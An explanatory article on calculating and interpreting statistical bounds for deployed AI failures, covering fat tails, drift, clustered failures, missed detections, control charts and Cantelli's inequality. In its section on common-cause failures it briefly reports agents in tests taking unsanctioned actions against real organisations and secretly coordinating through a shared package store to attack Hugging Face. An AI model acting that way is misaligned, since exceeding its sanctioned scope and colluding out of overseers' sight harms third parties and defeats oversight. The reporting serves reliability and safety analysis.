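# Statistical bounds on AI deployment failures when the data are fat-tailed and non-stationary

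## What a bound on deployment failures claims

A statistical bound on AI failures is a number, calculated from past data, that some quantity should stay below with a stated probability. Operators of deployed AI systems use such bounds to decide when to raise an alarm, and auditors use them to judge whether a system may keep running. A common method takes the average number of failures per day in the past, adds three standard deviations, and assigns the result a confidence such as 99.9%. Interpreting the result is harder than calculating it, because one record of failures can support several different statements, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

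A failure is an outcome of a deployed AI system that counts as unacceptable under a written rule. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say such a rule should cover unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as well as wrong answers. They count it as a success when an agent stops and passes a doubtful case to a human reviewer.

A hypothetical service handles 100,000 agent tasks a day. In each task, a language model uses software tools to do a job for a customer, such as changing a booking. Over the past 60 days, called the reference period, the operator logged 1,200 failures, a mean of 20 a day with a standard deviation of 5. The exposure, meaning the number of tasks in which a failure could have occurred, is 6 million.

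The mean is the total divided by the number of days. The standard deviation measures how far a typical day lies from the mean of 20. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean. Because of the squaring, one very bad day counts for far more than several slightly bad ones. A quantile is the value that a given share of observations does not exceed, so 95 days in 100 stay at or below the 95% quantile of the daily counts. Conversely, a tail probability starts from a value and gives the chance that an observation exceeds it.

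The mean and standard deviation completely determine a normal distribution, or bell curve. About 68% of observations lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and the chance of landing more than three above it is 0.00135, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Three standard deviations above the invented mean is 35 failures, so if the daily counts were normally distributed, a day with more than that would come about once in 740 days.

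### Four claims from one log

With this log on the desk, an operator might write any of the following in a safety report:

- Tomorrow the service will have no more than 35 failures.
- In the long run the service fails on no more than 21.1 of every 100,000 tasks.
- The service causes, on average, no more than one cent of harm per task.
- No single failure in the coming year will cost more than $1 million.

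The limit on tomorrow's count applies to a single day, so it must allow for daily variation. A longer log will not lower it much, because that variation remains. The bound on the long-run rate applies to an average, in which good and bad days partly cancel. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of a 60-day mean is 5 divided by the square root of 60, or about 0.65 failures. A one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 of these standard deviations above 20, or about 21.1. A log four times as long would halve the margin. An operator who mistakenly used 21 as the daily limit would get false alarms on roughly four days in ten, and an auditor who used 35 as the long-run bound would accept a service whose failure rate had risen by 75%.

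A failure rate also depends on its denominator, such as miles driven or tasks handled. Pan and colleagues analysed the disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, not crashes) that four makers of self-driving cars reported from California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported the most, 224, while Zoox reported 58. But Waymo had the lowest rate of the four per thousand miles, 0.083, and Zoox had the highest, 0.593. Similarly, if the invented service grew to 200,000 tasks a day, its failure count would double even if its failure rate stayed the same. The limit on tomorrow's count would then fail, although the bound on the rate would still hold.

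Average harm per task also depends on severity, the size of the harm or loss that one failure causes. Pan and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the mean severity of a violation. A count of failures reflects only the first factor. Suppose that 1,199 of the 1,200 invented failures cost $10 each and the remaining one, a mistaken bulk payment, cost $1 million. The average harm over 6 million tasks is then about 17 cents. Without that payment it is 0.2 cents, 84 times less, though the failure rate is almost the same. Pan and colleagues say this pattern is common among AI agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. They give no measured distribution of severity, and they say nobody has yet built the field repository that could supply one.

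An average gives very little information about the worst failure of the coming year, which is an extreme. At the present rate the service will have about 7,300 failures in a year, six times as many as are in the log. If past and future failures come from the same source in no particular order, each of the combined 8,500 is equally likely to be the costliest (ties aside). The chance that next year brings a new record is then 7,300 in 8,500, or 86%, whatever the distribution of costs. An operator who sets the limit at the largest loss on file, as in the last sentence of the list, should therefore expect an exceedance, which is an observation above the limit. How far the new record will exceed the old one depends on the shape of the tail, which extreme value methods try to estimate.

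### Confidence and coverage

The percentage attached to a bound also has more than one meaning. For the long-run rate, 95% confidence describes the method. If the operator could repeat the same 60 days many times and recalculate the bound each time, 95% of those bounds would lie above the true rate. For tomorrow's count, which has no fixed true value, the percentage is the chance that the count stays within the bound. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a coverage region as a set of values that "with specified probability, is believed to include the true value", and that belief rests on assumptions.

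A bound's stated confidence is the probability that it holds if the calculation's assumptions are true, while its actual coverage is how often it holds on later data. If a daily limit with a stated confidence of 99.9% fails on one day in 50, its actual coverage is 98%, and it fails twenty times as often as expected.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) uses "confidence" in a third sense, for scores that come from the model itself, such as those based on the probabilities it assigns to its next words. It reserves "validity" for whether an uncertainty statement has its stated meaning under the conditions of deployment. A service can therefore log a high score for every task without having a valid bound on its failures.

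### What a textbook bound assumes

*Underlying Assumptions*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, gives four conditions for data from a measurement process. The data should behave like random drawings, from a fixed distribution, with a fixed location (centre) and a fixed variation (spread). These conditions don't imply that the distribution is a bell curve, and unless its shape is known, the three-standard-deviation rule doesn't correspond to any particular tail probability.

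Random drawing implies independence, so the failure of one task carries no information about the next. Agents that share a model or a tool can easily violate this assumption. In the California data, Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events at a smoothly changing rate would produce. Under a model that assumed such events, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly. When Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variance, the estimated trend stayed the same but became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Clustered months, a changed fleet or a different mix of routes could each have caused the extra variance, and the correction does not distinguish between these causes.

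A fixed distribution means that the future resembles the reference period. Xie doubts that deployed language models satisfy even a weaker condition called exchangeability, under which the order of the observations carries no information. Prompts arrive over time, users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model. Pan and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt, policy, model, tools or workflow may invalidate evidence from the previous configuration. If so, an operator who changes the prompt every two weeks never has a full 60-day reference period.

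### Fat tails and non-stationary processes

In a fat tail, extreme values become rarer only as a power of their size. Doubling a large loss divides its probability by about the same factor however large the loss already was, whereas on a bell curve each doubling cuts the probability far more than the one before. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* illustrates the difference with height and wealth. If two people's heights add up to 4.1 metres, each is most likely 2.05 metres tall, but if two people together own $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. The tail index, ξ, measures how fat the tail is. The probability of exceeding x falls roughly as x to the power −1/ξ, so a larger ξ means a slower fall. ξ is zero for exponential tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*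 (2014) gives conditions that, in terms of ξ, mean a power law has a finite variance only when ξ is below 1/2 and a finite mean only when ξ is below 1. When ξ is 0.7, a standard deviation can still be computed from logged losses, but it has no true value to estimate because the variance is infinite.

A non-stationary process has a distribution that changes over time, either by slow drift or by a sudden step. For example, sixty outdoor temperature readings from a northern June and July have a fairly steady mean and a modest standard deviation, but almost every day in January would fall below a limit set three standard deviations under that mean, even though those temperatures are normal for January. The invented service would drift if customers gradually brought it harder jobs, and would change suddenly on the day the developer replaced the model. Non-stationarity doesn't require a fat tail,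 but the two can look alike in a log. Taleb (2019) notes in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that a varying spread puts more weight into the extremes, so pooled data from calm and turbulent weeks can look like a single process with fat tails.

### Why a failure indicator is thin-tailed when its cost may not be

A task's failure indicator is 1 if the task failed and 0 if it did not. This is a Bernoulli variable, which *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* places near the bottom of its ranking of distributions by tail thickness, just above a variable with only one possible outcome. The indicator cannot exceed 1, so no single task can move the average over n tasks by more than 1/n. If p is the probability of failure, the indicator's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is never more than one half. Taleb shows that the distribution of the share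 of ones in a long series approaches a bell curve with standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n), whatever the distribution of the underlying variable that determines whether a task fails. With p at 0.0002 and n at 6 million, this standard deviation is 0.58 failures per 100,000 tasks, close to the 0.65 estimated from the scatter of the daily counts. It is the same whether a failure costs $10 or $1 million.

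The failure rate can still drift, however, and tasks can still fail together. The daily count is the sum of 100,000 indicators, one per task. If tasks fail independently at a steady rate, this sum has a thin tail and a standard deviation of about 4.5. If instead all tasks fail together on one day in 5,000 and none fail on other days, each task still fails with probability 0.0002 and the long-run mean is still 20 failures a day. But a 60-day log would have an almost 99% chance of containing no failures, and the bad day would bring 100,000. Real services lie somewhere between these cases, with incidents of many sizes. The count cannot exceed 100,000, so its tail is strictly bounded, but Taleb treats variables with a remote ceiling as unbounded for practical purposes, and a ceiling 5,000 times the mean seems remote enough.

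The count therefore depends on how many failures each incident contains, where an incident is one cause together with everything it breaks. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, part of the online textbook *The AI Safety Book*, compares shark attacks with forest fires. A shark usually cannot attack many people at once, so even the deadliest attacks account for a small share of all victims. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may destroy more forest than all the others together. In an AI deployment, a wrong answer to one customer is like a shark attack, while a faulty tool description that every agent loads is like a forest fire.

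Severity can be fat-tailed even when failures come singly. An operator can reduce it to a yes-or-no indicator by recording only whether a failure caused a loss above some threshold K. The frequency of such failures is much easier to bound. To show what the indicator leaves out, Taleb compares K times the probability of exceeding K with the amount that losses above K contribute to the average loss. Under a bell curve, the two nearly agree when K is far out in the tail; at a tail probability of 1 in 1,000, the actual contribution is less than a tenth larger. Under a power law, it is larger by a factor of 1/(1−ξ), however high the threshold. For ξ of about 0.86, which corresponds to the old rule that 20% of people own 80% of the land, the factor is above 7. Value at risk, a quantile of losses used in finance, differs from the average loss beyond that quantile by the same factor.

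Taleb also calls calibration on yes-or-no events an academic exercise outside narrow binary bets, which seems too strong for an audit. If the rule is yes or no, for instance that an agent must never open another customer's file, the auditor has to bound the rate of violations. That rate becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of harm. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, describes an insurer that eliminates 95% of fires, all of the more frequent kind, but still has an infinite expected loss because the rare enormous fires determine it. An infinite average is an extreme assumption, but the invented service behaves much the same without it. If fixing the $10 errors cuts its failures from 1,200 to 60 but the cause of the bulk payment remains, the failure rate drops by 95% while the average harm goes from 16.9 cents per task to 16.7.

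The right method depends on which quantity is being bounded. Methods for bounded variables suit the failure rate if they allow for dependence and change over time. They suit average harm only if something caps the loss from one task, such as a payment limit that the agent cannot override. Otherwise, the bound needs an assumption about the tail. Bounding the worst failure of the year requires extreme value methods, and a limit on the number of failures tomorrow depends on how many tasks a single cause can break.

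## Preparing and inspecting the failure record

Each of these bounds is calculated from a record of past failures, so a poorly kept record makes the bound unreliable even if the formula is sound. An operator prepares the record in six steps: write down what counts as a failure, record the exposure, record the severity of each failure, note the version and date, group failures by cause, and estimate how many failures the detector missed. The operator then runs a few checks to see whether the record fits the assumptions of the method they plan to use.

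### What goes into the record

The failure rule must be written down before counting starts, because changing the rule changes the count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline outputs, produces a higher failure rate from the same model. An operator who tightens the rule on day 31 of a 60-day record therefore has two separate 30-day records, unless someone rescores the earlier tasks under the new rule. The rule must also define what counts as one failure. If an agent sends the same wrong refund to 40 customers within one task, that could count as one failure or 40. The invented service counts failed tasks, so it records one failure.

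Some counting rules use a proxy for the failure that matters. For example, the self-driving data of Pan and colleagues include disengagements, which were not logged when a car did something dangerous and nobody took over. Pan and colleagues also advise against adding collisions to the same count without a model of severity, since collisions are rarer and do more harm.

The log should record exposure every day, including days without failures. Pan and colleagues report that AI failure records rarely contain exposure, so their counts can't be converted to rates. They use published accounts of incidents only to classify causes. They consider a register of incidents involving AI agents useful for looking up similar cases but not for estimating how often such cases happen. The unit of exposure should reflect the opportunities to fail. For the invented service, tool calls may be a better unit than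 tasks if a task with 200 calls has far more chances to go wrong than a task with two. Exposure can also change from day to day. If the service has 12 failures among 50,000 tasks on a public holiday, the count is low, but the rate is 24 per 100,000, above the usual 20.

The log should record the loss from each failure in money or hours and note whether the amount is final. Severity scores with a low maximum understate the largest losses. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes a failure budget that gives a critical failure a weight of 3, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. On that scale, the mistaken $1 million payment counts as at most six $10 errors, although it cost as much as 100,000 of them. Such weights may help a team decide what to fix first, but recording only the weights removes the tail from the data.

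Even exact losses cover only what has already happened. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) calculate an expected loss by multiplying each outcome's observed frequency by its loss and summing the results. An outcome that hasn't occurred yet has an observed frequency of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, however large its loss would be. They acknowledge that tail events may remain unobserved.

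Each entry also needs the date of the failure, the date someone found it (late discoveries complicate live monitoring), and the version of everything that could have affected it, including the detector. A supplier's version number may not be enough. Bajaj recounts that in March 2023 developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface learned from forum reports that its behaviour had changed without an announced update. This was about a week after the change began, and no production alert had fired. An operator who depends on a hosted model can log the length of its outputs and their similarity to earlier ones, which may reveal unannounced changes.

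### Failures with a common cause

The next step is to give all failures caused by the same faulty tool, prompt or update the same incident number. If these failures are counted as independent, the log can look far more informative than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such a case in July 2026. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. If the actions had been independent and equally likely in every run, the number per run would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 19/122, or 0.156. The chance of at least one action in a given run would then be 1 − e^(−0.156), or 14.4%, so about 18 runs would be expected to contain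 one, compared with the 10 observed.

The runs used different models, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining 44 runs had none. Calculating separately for each model gives about 16 affected runs, still well above 10. AISI attributes the cases mainly to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left accounts and instructions in public, which later agents found and used, so even the runs were not independent. The counts don't yield a failure rate for either model, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

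OpenAI had a much larger cluster the same month, after it launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent was meant to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal package store, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other there. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This would add about 700 entries to a log of failed runs but only one to a log of incidents. The operator needs both counts, because the first shows how large an incident can get and the second shows that there is only one case from which to estimate how often such incidents occur.

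Survey statisticians measure the information lost to clustering by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. For clusters of equal size m, it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. For failures as rare as one in 5,000, a ρ of 0.1 has a simple interpretation: once one task in a cluster has failed, each of the others fails with a probability of about 10%.

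Suppose the invented service's 100,000 daily tasks arrive in batches of 50, each batch sharing one customer's settings, and the correlation within batches, ρ, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 100,000 tasks provide as much information as about 17,000 independent ones. Margins of error are about 2.4 times (the square root of 5.9) as wide as they would be if all the tasks were independent.

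A tiny correlation also matters if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of language models on the MMLU-Pro question benchmark, treating its 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 questions each. Within a subject, the median correlation of the score differences was 0.001. The median design effect was still 1.88, and for one pair of models it reached 31.5. With just 14 clusters, the individual correlations are uncertain.

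Real incidents also differ in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends the average cluster size as a reasonable substitute for m, which works when the sizes are similar. If every cluster has the same ρ, the exact formula uses an average weighted by cluster size, which a single huge cluster can dominate. Take 1,000 batches of 50 tasks plus one batch of 50,000, with ρ again at 0.1. Using the ordinary average of about 100 tasks gives an effective sample of about 9,200, while using the weighted average of 25,025 gives about 40.

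The operator rarely knows ρ in advance and often can't confirm that it is zero. Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that users who reach a closed model through a supplier's interface can't verify that repeated runs are independent. It is safer to estimate ρ from the incident numbers in the log and treat the result as a minimum, since an unnoticed shared cause would make the true value higher.

### Failures the detector missed

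A log contains only detected failures. AISI's agents began acting outside their scope on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July. A later review of all the runs produced the full list of 19 actions.

Bajaj calls an incident silent if no monitoring alert fired and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. Of 36 verifiable public incidents drawn from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and press reports, 19 (53%) were silent. This figure excludes 14 synthetic incidents that Bajaj built to cover rare types.

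The 53% figure is too unreliable to use as a correction factor. Public sources favour severe cases and can't include incidents that nobody discovered. Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second rater checked 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, but checked only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the evaluation system, which are silent by Bajaj's definition. Without that type, 14 of 31 incidents were silent, or 45%. The differences between types are more useful to an operator. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, compared with 8 of the 13 safety and compliance failures. A service that monitors only error rates and response times will therefore record its crashes fairly completely but may miss many of its privacy breaches.

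To correct its own log, an operator needs two properties of the detector. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable tasks that it leaves alone. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as judges, combines them:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

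When failures are rare, this formula is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Suppose the 1,200 entries in the invented log were unchecked flags from a detector with a sensitivity of 80%. If the detector wrongly flags one acceptable task in 20,000, the estimate is 1,125 real failures. At one in 10,000 the estimate is 750, and at one in 5,000 it is zero. An operator would have to review tens of thousands of acceptable tasks to tell these false-alarm rates apart. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same problem when violations are more common. If 0.1% of items are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false alarms.

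A more practical method treats the flagged and unflagged tasks separately. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a language model to search police crash reports for pregnancies and fetal harm. It corrected the flagged reports for false alarms, then estimated the misses from a sample of the unflagged ones. Real cases are common enough among flagged reports for the correction to work. The operator of the invented service could have people check all 1,200 flagged tasks and then review a random sample of the rest. Multiplying the share of failures in that sample by the number of unflagged tasks (almost 6 million) gives the estimated number of misses.

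The sample has to be large. One failure among 3,000 reviewed tasks would imply about 2,000 misses, more failures than the whole log contains. Even if the detector had missed 6,000 failures, or one in every 1,000 unflagged tasks, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily from tasks the detector nearly flagged, provided that they record the sampling probabilities and weight the results accordingly.

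If a detector flags few failures, that is weak evidence that few occurred. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged customer-transaction agents in production and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. On one batch it flagged nothing, so the Rogan–Gladen formula, which adjusts the flagged rate for detector error, had no positive rate to adjust.

Asking the same judge to rate an item again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model on the VerifyBench benchmark were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Because of the design effect, the effective number of ratings can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings, however many are collected. Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective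 Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones on its test data. So if two detectors each miss 20% of failures, the operator should not assume that only 4% get past both.

### Checks on the finished record

For daily counts, a good first check is the variance divided by the mean. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so the ratio should be close to 1 if failures are independent and their rate is steady. Under those conditions, the ratio for a 60-day log would fall between about 0.67 and 1.39 in 19 cases out of 20. The invented log has a variance of 25 and a mean of 20, so its ratio of 1.25 is within that range. If the same 1,200 failures had come as 15 a day on 57 days and 115 a day on the other three, the mean would still be 20, but the ratio would be about 24.

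Pan and colleagues calculated a version of this ratio that allows for mileage and a trend. It was about 2 for Waymo, 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox and 2.99 for Pony AI. They multiplied the standard errors by the square root of the ratio, which is about 1.7 for Pony AI. Pony AI's improvement per mile remained clear after this correction. Figures from self-driving cars don't show what range is normal for AI agents, and Pan and colleagues list dispersion models for agents as future work.

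When failures are rare, exposure is steady and clusters don't span more than one day, the ratio also estimates the design effect. The ratio of 1.25 in the invented log is far below the 5.9 calculated for batches of 50 with ρ at 0.1. Batches of that size would give 1.25 only if ρ were about 0.005. A ratio far below 1 also deserves attention, because it may mean that reviewers can confirm only a fixed number of failures a day, so that the log measures their capacity instead of how many failures occurred.

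The variance ratio ignores the order of the days. Sorting the 60 counts from lowest to highest would leave the ratio unchanged, even though the sorted log would show a service steadily getting worse. Autocorrelation, the correlation between each day's count and the count a fixed number of days (the lag) later, detects such trends. If the days are independent, it mostly stays within about 0.26 of zero in a 60-day log. A high value at a lag of one day that declines slowly at longer lags suggests drift, while a peak at seven days suggests a weekly cycle. Positive autocorrelation also reduces the information in the log. If it is 0.5 at a lag of one day and halves with each further day, 60 days provide about as much information about the mean as 20 independent days.

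A plot of the daily failure rate, with a vertical line at every version change, helps locate the cause. If the failure rate is stable, the points scatter around the same level on both sides of each line. Suppose instead that the old model averaged 16 failures a day for 30 days and the new one averaged 24 a day for the next 30, with all failures independent. The variance ratio would be about 1 within each version but 1.8 for the pooled log, and the pooled mean of 20 would match neither version's rate. The plot needs enough data per version, however. After five days at 20 failures a day, chance alone moves the estimated level by about 10%.

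Losses need different checks, beginning with the largest loss's share of the total. If the 1,200 losses followed a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the largest would typically make up about 0.6% of the total. For a power law with a tail index ξ of 0.7, it would typically make up around 5%, and sometimes far more. In the invented log, the mistaken payment makes up 98.8%. It helps to recalculate the share after each loss. In a thin-tailed log it shrinks towards zero as the log grows, whereas in a fat-tailed one it shrinks slowly and jumps back up whenever a loss exceeds all the earlier ones.

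The mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold, the average amount by which all losses above the threshold exceed it. The line is flat for an exponential tail and falls for a normal distribution. For a power law with tail index ξ below 1, it rises with slope ξ/(1−ξ). At ξ = 0.5 the slope is 1, so losses above $1,000 exceed $1,000 by an average of another $1,000, and losses above $10,000 exceed $10,000 by an average of another $10,000. A rising line is a reason to estimate the tail index before trusting any standard deviation of the losses.

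The right-hand end of the plot is unreliable because each point there averages only a few losses. If ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite, although the plotted values remain finite. The plot also can't help when there are too few distinct losses. In the invented log, 1,199 losses are exactly $10, so any threshold from $10 up to the largest loss has only that loss above it. That loss proves that enormous losses can happen, but it gives no information about the shape of the tail.

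### Drift that looks like a fat tail

Some records fail these checks even though no single day has a fat-tailed distribution. Suppose a daily measurement follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on 95% of days and 5 on the rest, perhaps because a supplier is testing changes on those days. The pooled variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 25, or 2.2, so the pooled standard deviation is about 1.48.

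Kurtosis, a common measure of how much extreme values matter, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for any bell curve, but for the pooled data it is 3 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 625) / 2.2², or almost 20. A limit set at the mean plus three standard deviations is 4.45. The measurement exceeds this limit on about 0.9% of days, or once in 107 days, compared with once in 740 for a bell curve. Nearly all of these days are turbulent ones, when almost one measurement in five is above the limit.

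The mean-excess plot is misleading here too. At thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, the mean excess is about 0.9, 1.7 and 2.8, close to the line for a power law with ξ near one half. Above a threshold of 4 it falls, to 2.6 at 5 and 1.9 at 10, because values that large come only from the turbulent days, which follow a bell curve. But a 60-day log would contain, on average, one value above 3, so the operator would not see the plot turn down after its initial rise.

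If the turbulent days cluster together, the order of the days can separate the two explanations. The ordinary autocorrelation may still be near zero because measurements above and below zero cancel, but the squared measurements will be correlated from one day to the next. If the turbulent days are scattered at random, their order can't separate the explanations, and the operator has to look in the log for something those days share, such as a version, a customer or a tool.

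If the losses are fat-tailed, even an ordinary day can bring an extreme loss, so the bound has to allow for losses larger than any in the log. If the record instead mixes calm and turbulent days, the operator can set a separate limit for each kind, as long as they can tell at the start of a day which kind it will be. The operator should split the record only by something known before the failures occurred, such as the date of a model update, because removing every bad day as a special case would make almost any record look thin-tailed.

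## Setting a limit at the mean plus k standard deviations

The simplest limit an operator can calculate from a clean record is its mean plus some multiple, k, of its standard deviation. The method comes from factories. Walter Shewhart developed it at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the process average and control limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits suggests that the process has changed. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applies the same charts to groups of AI agents.

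### The procedure

The operator first chooses a reference period in which the service ran normally under one configuration. For the invented service this is the past 60 days. (Whether the period should stay fixed or roll forward depends on how the service drifts.)

The next step is to remove days when a known event caused extra failures. Shewhart's followers distinguish common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which a specific event adds. The limit should reflect only common causes. Suppose a broken booking tool produced 100 failures on one of the 60 days. Keeping that day would raise the mean to 21.3, the standard deviation to about 11.5 and the limit from 35 to 56, so a later day with 50 failures would not trigger an alarm. The operator can remove the day if they know what broke and have fixed it, but not just because it had many failures.

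Even when there is good reason to remove an incident day from the data, the resulting limit describes the service without such incidents. That works for an alarm, because the operator wants to be alerted to the next incident. But the operator has to put the day back to estimate how many failures customers should expect.

The operator then estimates the mean and standard deviation from the remaining days. Helm and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, with n − 1 in the denominator. Many control charts instead use the average moving range, which is the mean absolute difference between consecutive days. JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation* traces this method to L.H.C. Tippett in the 1950s and calls it standard when there is one value per period. If daily values are independent and normally distributed, the average moving range is 1.128 standard deviations, so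 the operator divides the average by 1.128 to estimate the standard deviation.

The two estimates disagree when the record contains a trend or a step. In the record where a new model raised the mean from 16 to 24 failures halfway through, the sample standard deviation is 6, which puts the limit at 38. The new model would almost never exceed it. A single jump barely affects the moving range, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 and a limit of 33.5. The new model exceeds that limit on nearly 3% of days, so the step would eventually show up on the chart. But the moving range underestimates the standard deviation when neighbouring days resemble each other. If the autocorrelation at a lag of one day is 0.5, the estimate is about 3.5 instead of 5. The limit falls to 30.6, and normally distributed counts would exceed it about once in 59 days.

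With k = 3, the limit for the invented service is 35 failures on a usual day of 100,000 tasks. On a holiday with 50,000 tasks, the expected count falls to 10, but the standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the mean, so halving the limit to 17.5 would set it too low. If the variance stays at 1.25 times the mean, the standard deviation is about 3.5 and the limit is 20.6.

Finally, the operator decides what an alarm will trigger and writes it down before the first alarm, because without a rule it is easy to explain each one away. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts* treats a point outside the limits as grounds for an investigation to find and remove the cause. For language models, Xie also lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review, and suspending one feature. The invented operator might have someone read all of a day's failures if the count is above 35, and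 restore the previous prompt if it is above 45.

The order of the days can also signal trouble, even if every day is inside the limits. In Open Oregon's example, 25 points in a row lie above the centre line and the next five lie below it, which is clearly not a random order. A lower limit is useful too. For the invented service it is 5 failures, and a day with fewer probably means the detector has stopped working.

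### How much the mean and standard deviation guarantee

If the daily counts follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding 35 is 0.135%, so the operator can state about 99.9% confidence in that limit. Without the bell curve assumption, the mean and standard deviation still bound this chance, but much more loosely. Three inequalities, each built on the one before, show how loose the bound is.

Markov's inequality uses only the mean and the fact that a count can't be negative. Let p be the share of days with at least a failures. Those days contribute at least a × p to the mean μ, and the other days contribute at least zero. So μ ≥ a × p, or

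p ≤ μ/a.

EECS 70's *Chebyshev's Inequality*, a set of university course notes, explains this bound with a seesaw that balances at the mean. For the invented service, a weight at 35 is 15 to the right of the balance point, and the counterweight can be at most 20 to the left, at zero. The seesaw balances only if no more than 20/35 of the weight, or 57%, is at 35. This bound is useless as a limit on bad days, but the other two proofs depend on it.

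To get Chebyshev's inequality, apply Markov's to the squared distance from the mean, (X − μ)², where X is the day's count. A square is never negative, and the mean of this one is the variance, σ². A day lies at least k standard deviations from the mean exactly when its squared distance is at least k²σ². Markov's inequality then gives

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ σ²/(k²σ²) = 1/k².

At k = 3 the bound is 11.1%, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. Both figures include unusually quiet days as well as bad ones.

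Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of only the bad days, those at least k standard deviations above the mean. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof. Let Z = (X − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which a day's value X exceeds the mean. Then Z has mean 0 and Z² has mean 1.

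1. The square (1 + kZ)² expands to 1 + 2kZ + k²Z², so its mean is 1 + 0 + k², or 1 + k².
2. On any day when Z is at least k, 1 + kZ is at least 1 + k², so the square is at least (1 + k²)².
3. By Markov's inequality, the share of such days is at most (1 + k²)/(1 + k²)², so

P(Z ≥ k) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

At k = 3, Cantelli's bound is 10%. Halving Chebyshev's 11.1% would give a one-sided bound of 5.6%, but Ion and colleagues show that halving is valid for symmetric distributions, and failure counts usually aren't symmetric, since they can rise much further above 20 than they can fall below it. Cantelli's bound is looser than half of Chebyshev's for any k above 1, although TU Berlin's *Chebyshev's Inequality* describes it as tighter.

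No better bound than Cantelli's is possible from the mean and standard deviation alone, because one distribution reaches it exactly. At k = 3 it has 35 failures on one day in ten and 18⅓ on the other nine. The mean is 3.5 + 16.5 = 20, and the variance is 0.1 × 15² + 0.9 × 1.67² = 25, both the same as in the invented log. (Real counts are whole numbers, so exceeding 35 means reaching 36. That is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound there is 8.9%.)

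A service with a steady background of failures and an occasional incident has roughly the shape of the worst case, although no service has exactly 18⅓ failures on every ordinary day. A supplier that tests changes on one day in ten could also produce this shape. The worst case for a high limit looks even more familiar, with about 20 failures on almost every day and 156 on one day in 741. These examples weaken a common criticism of Chebyshev's inequality, reported in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020), that only pathological distributions attain it.

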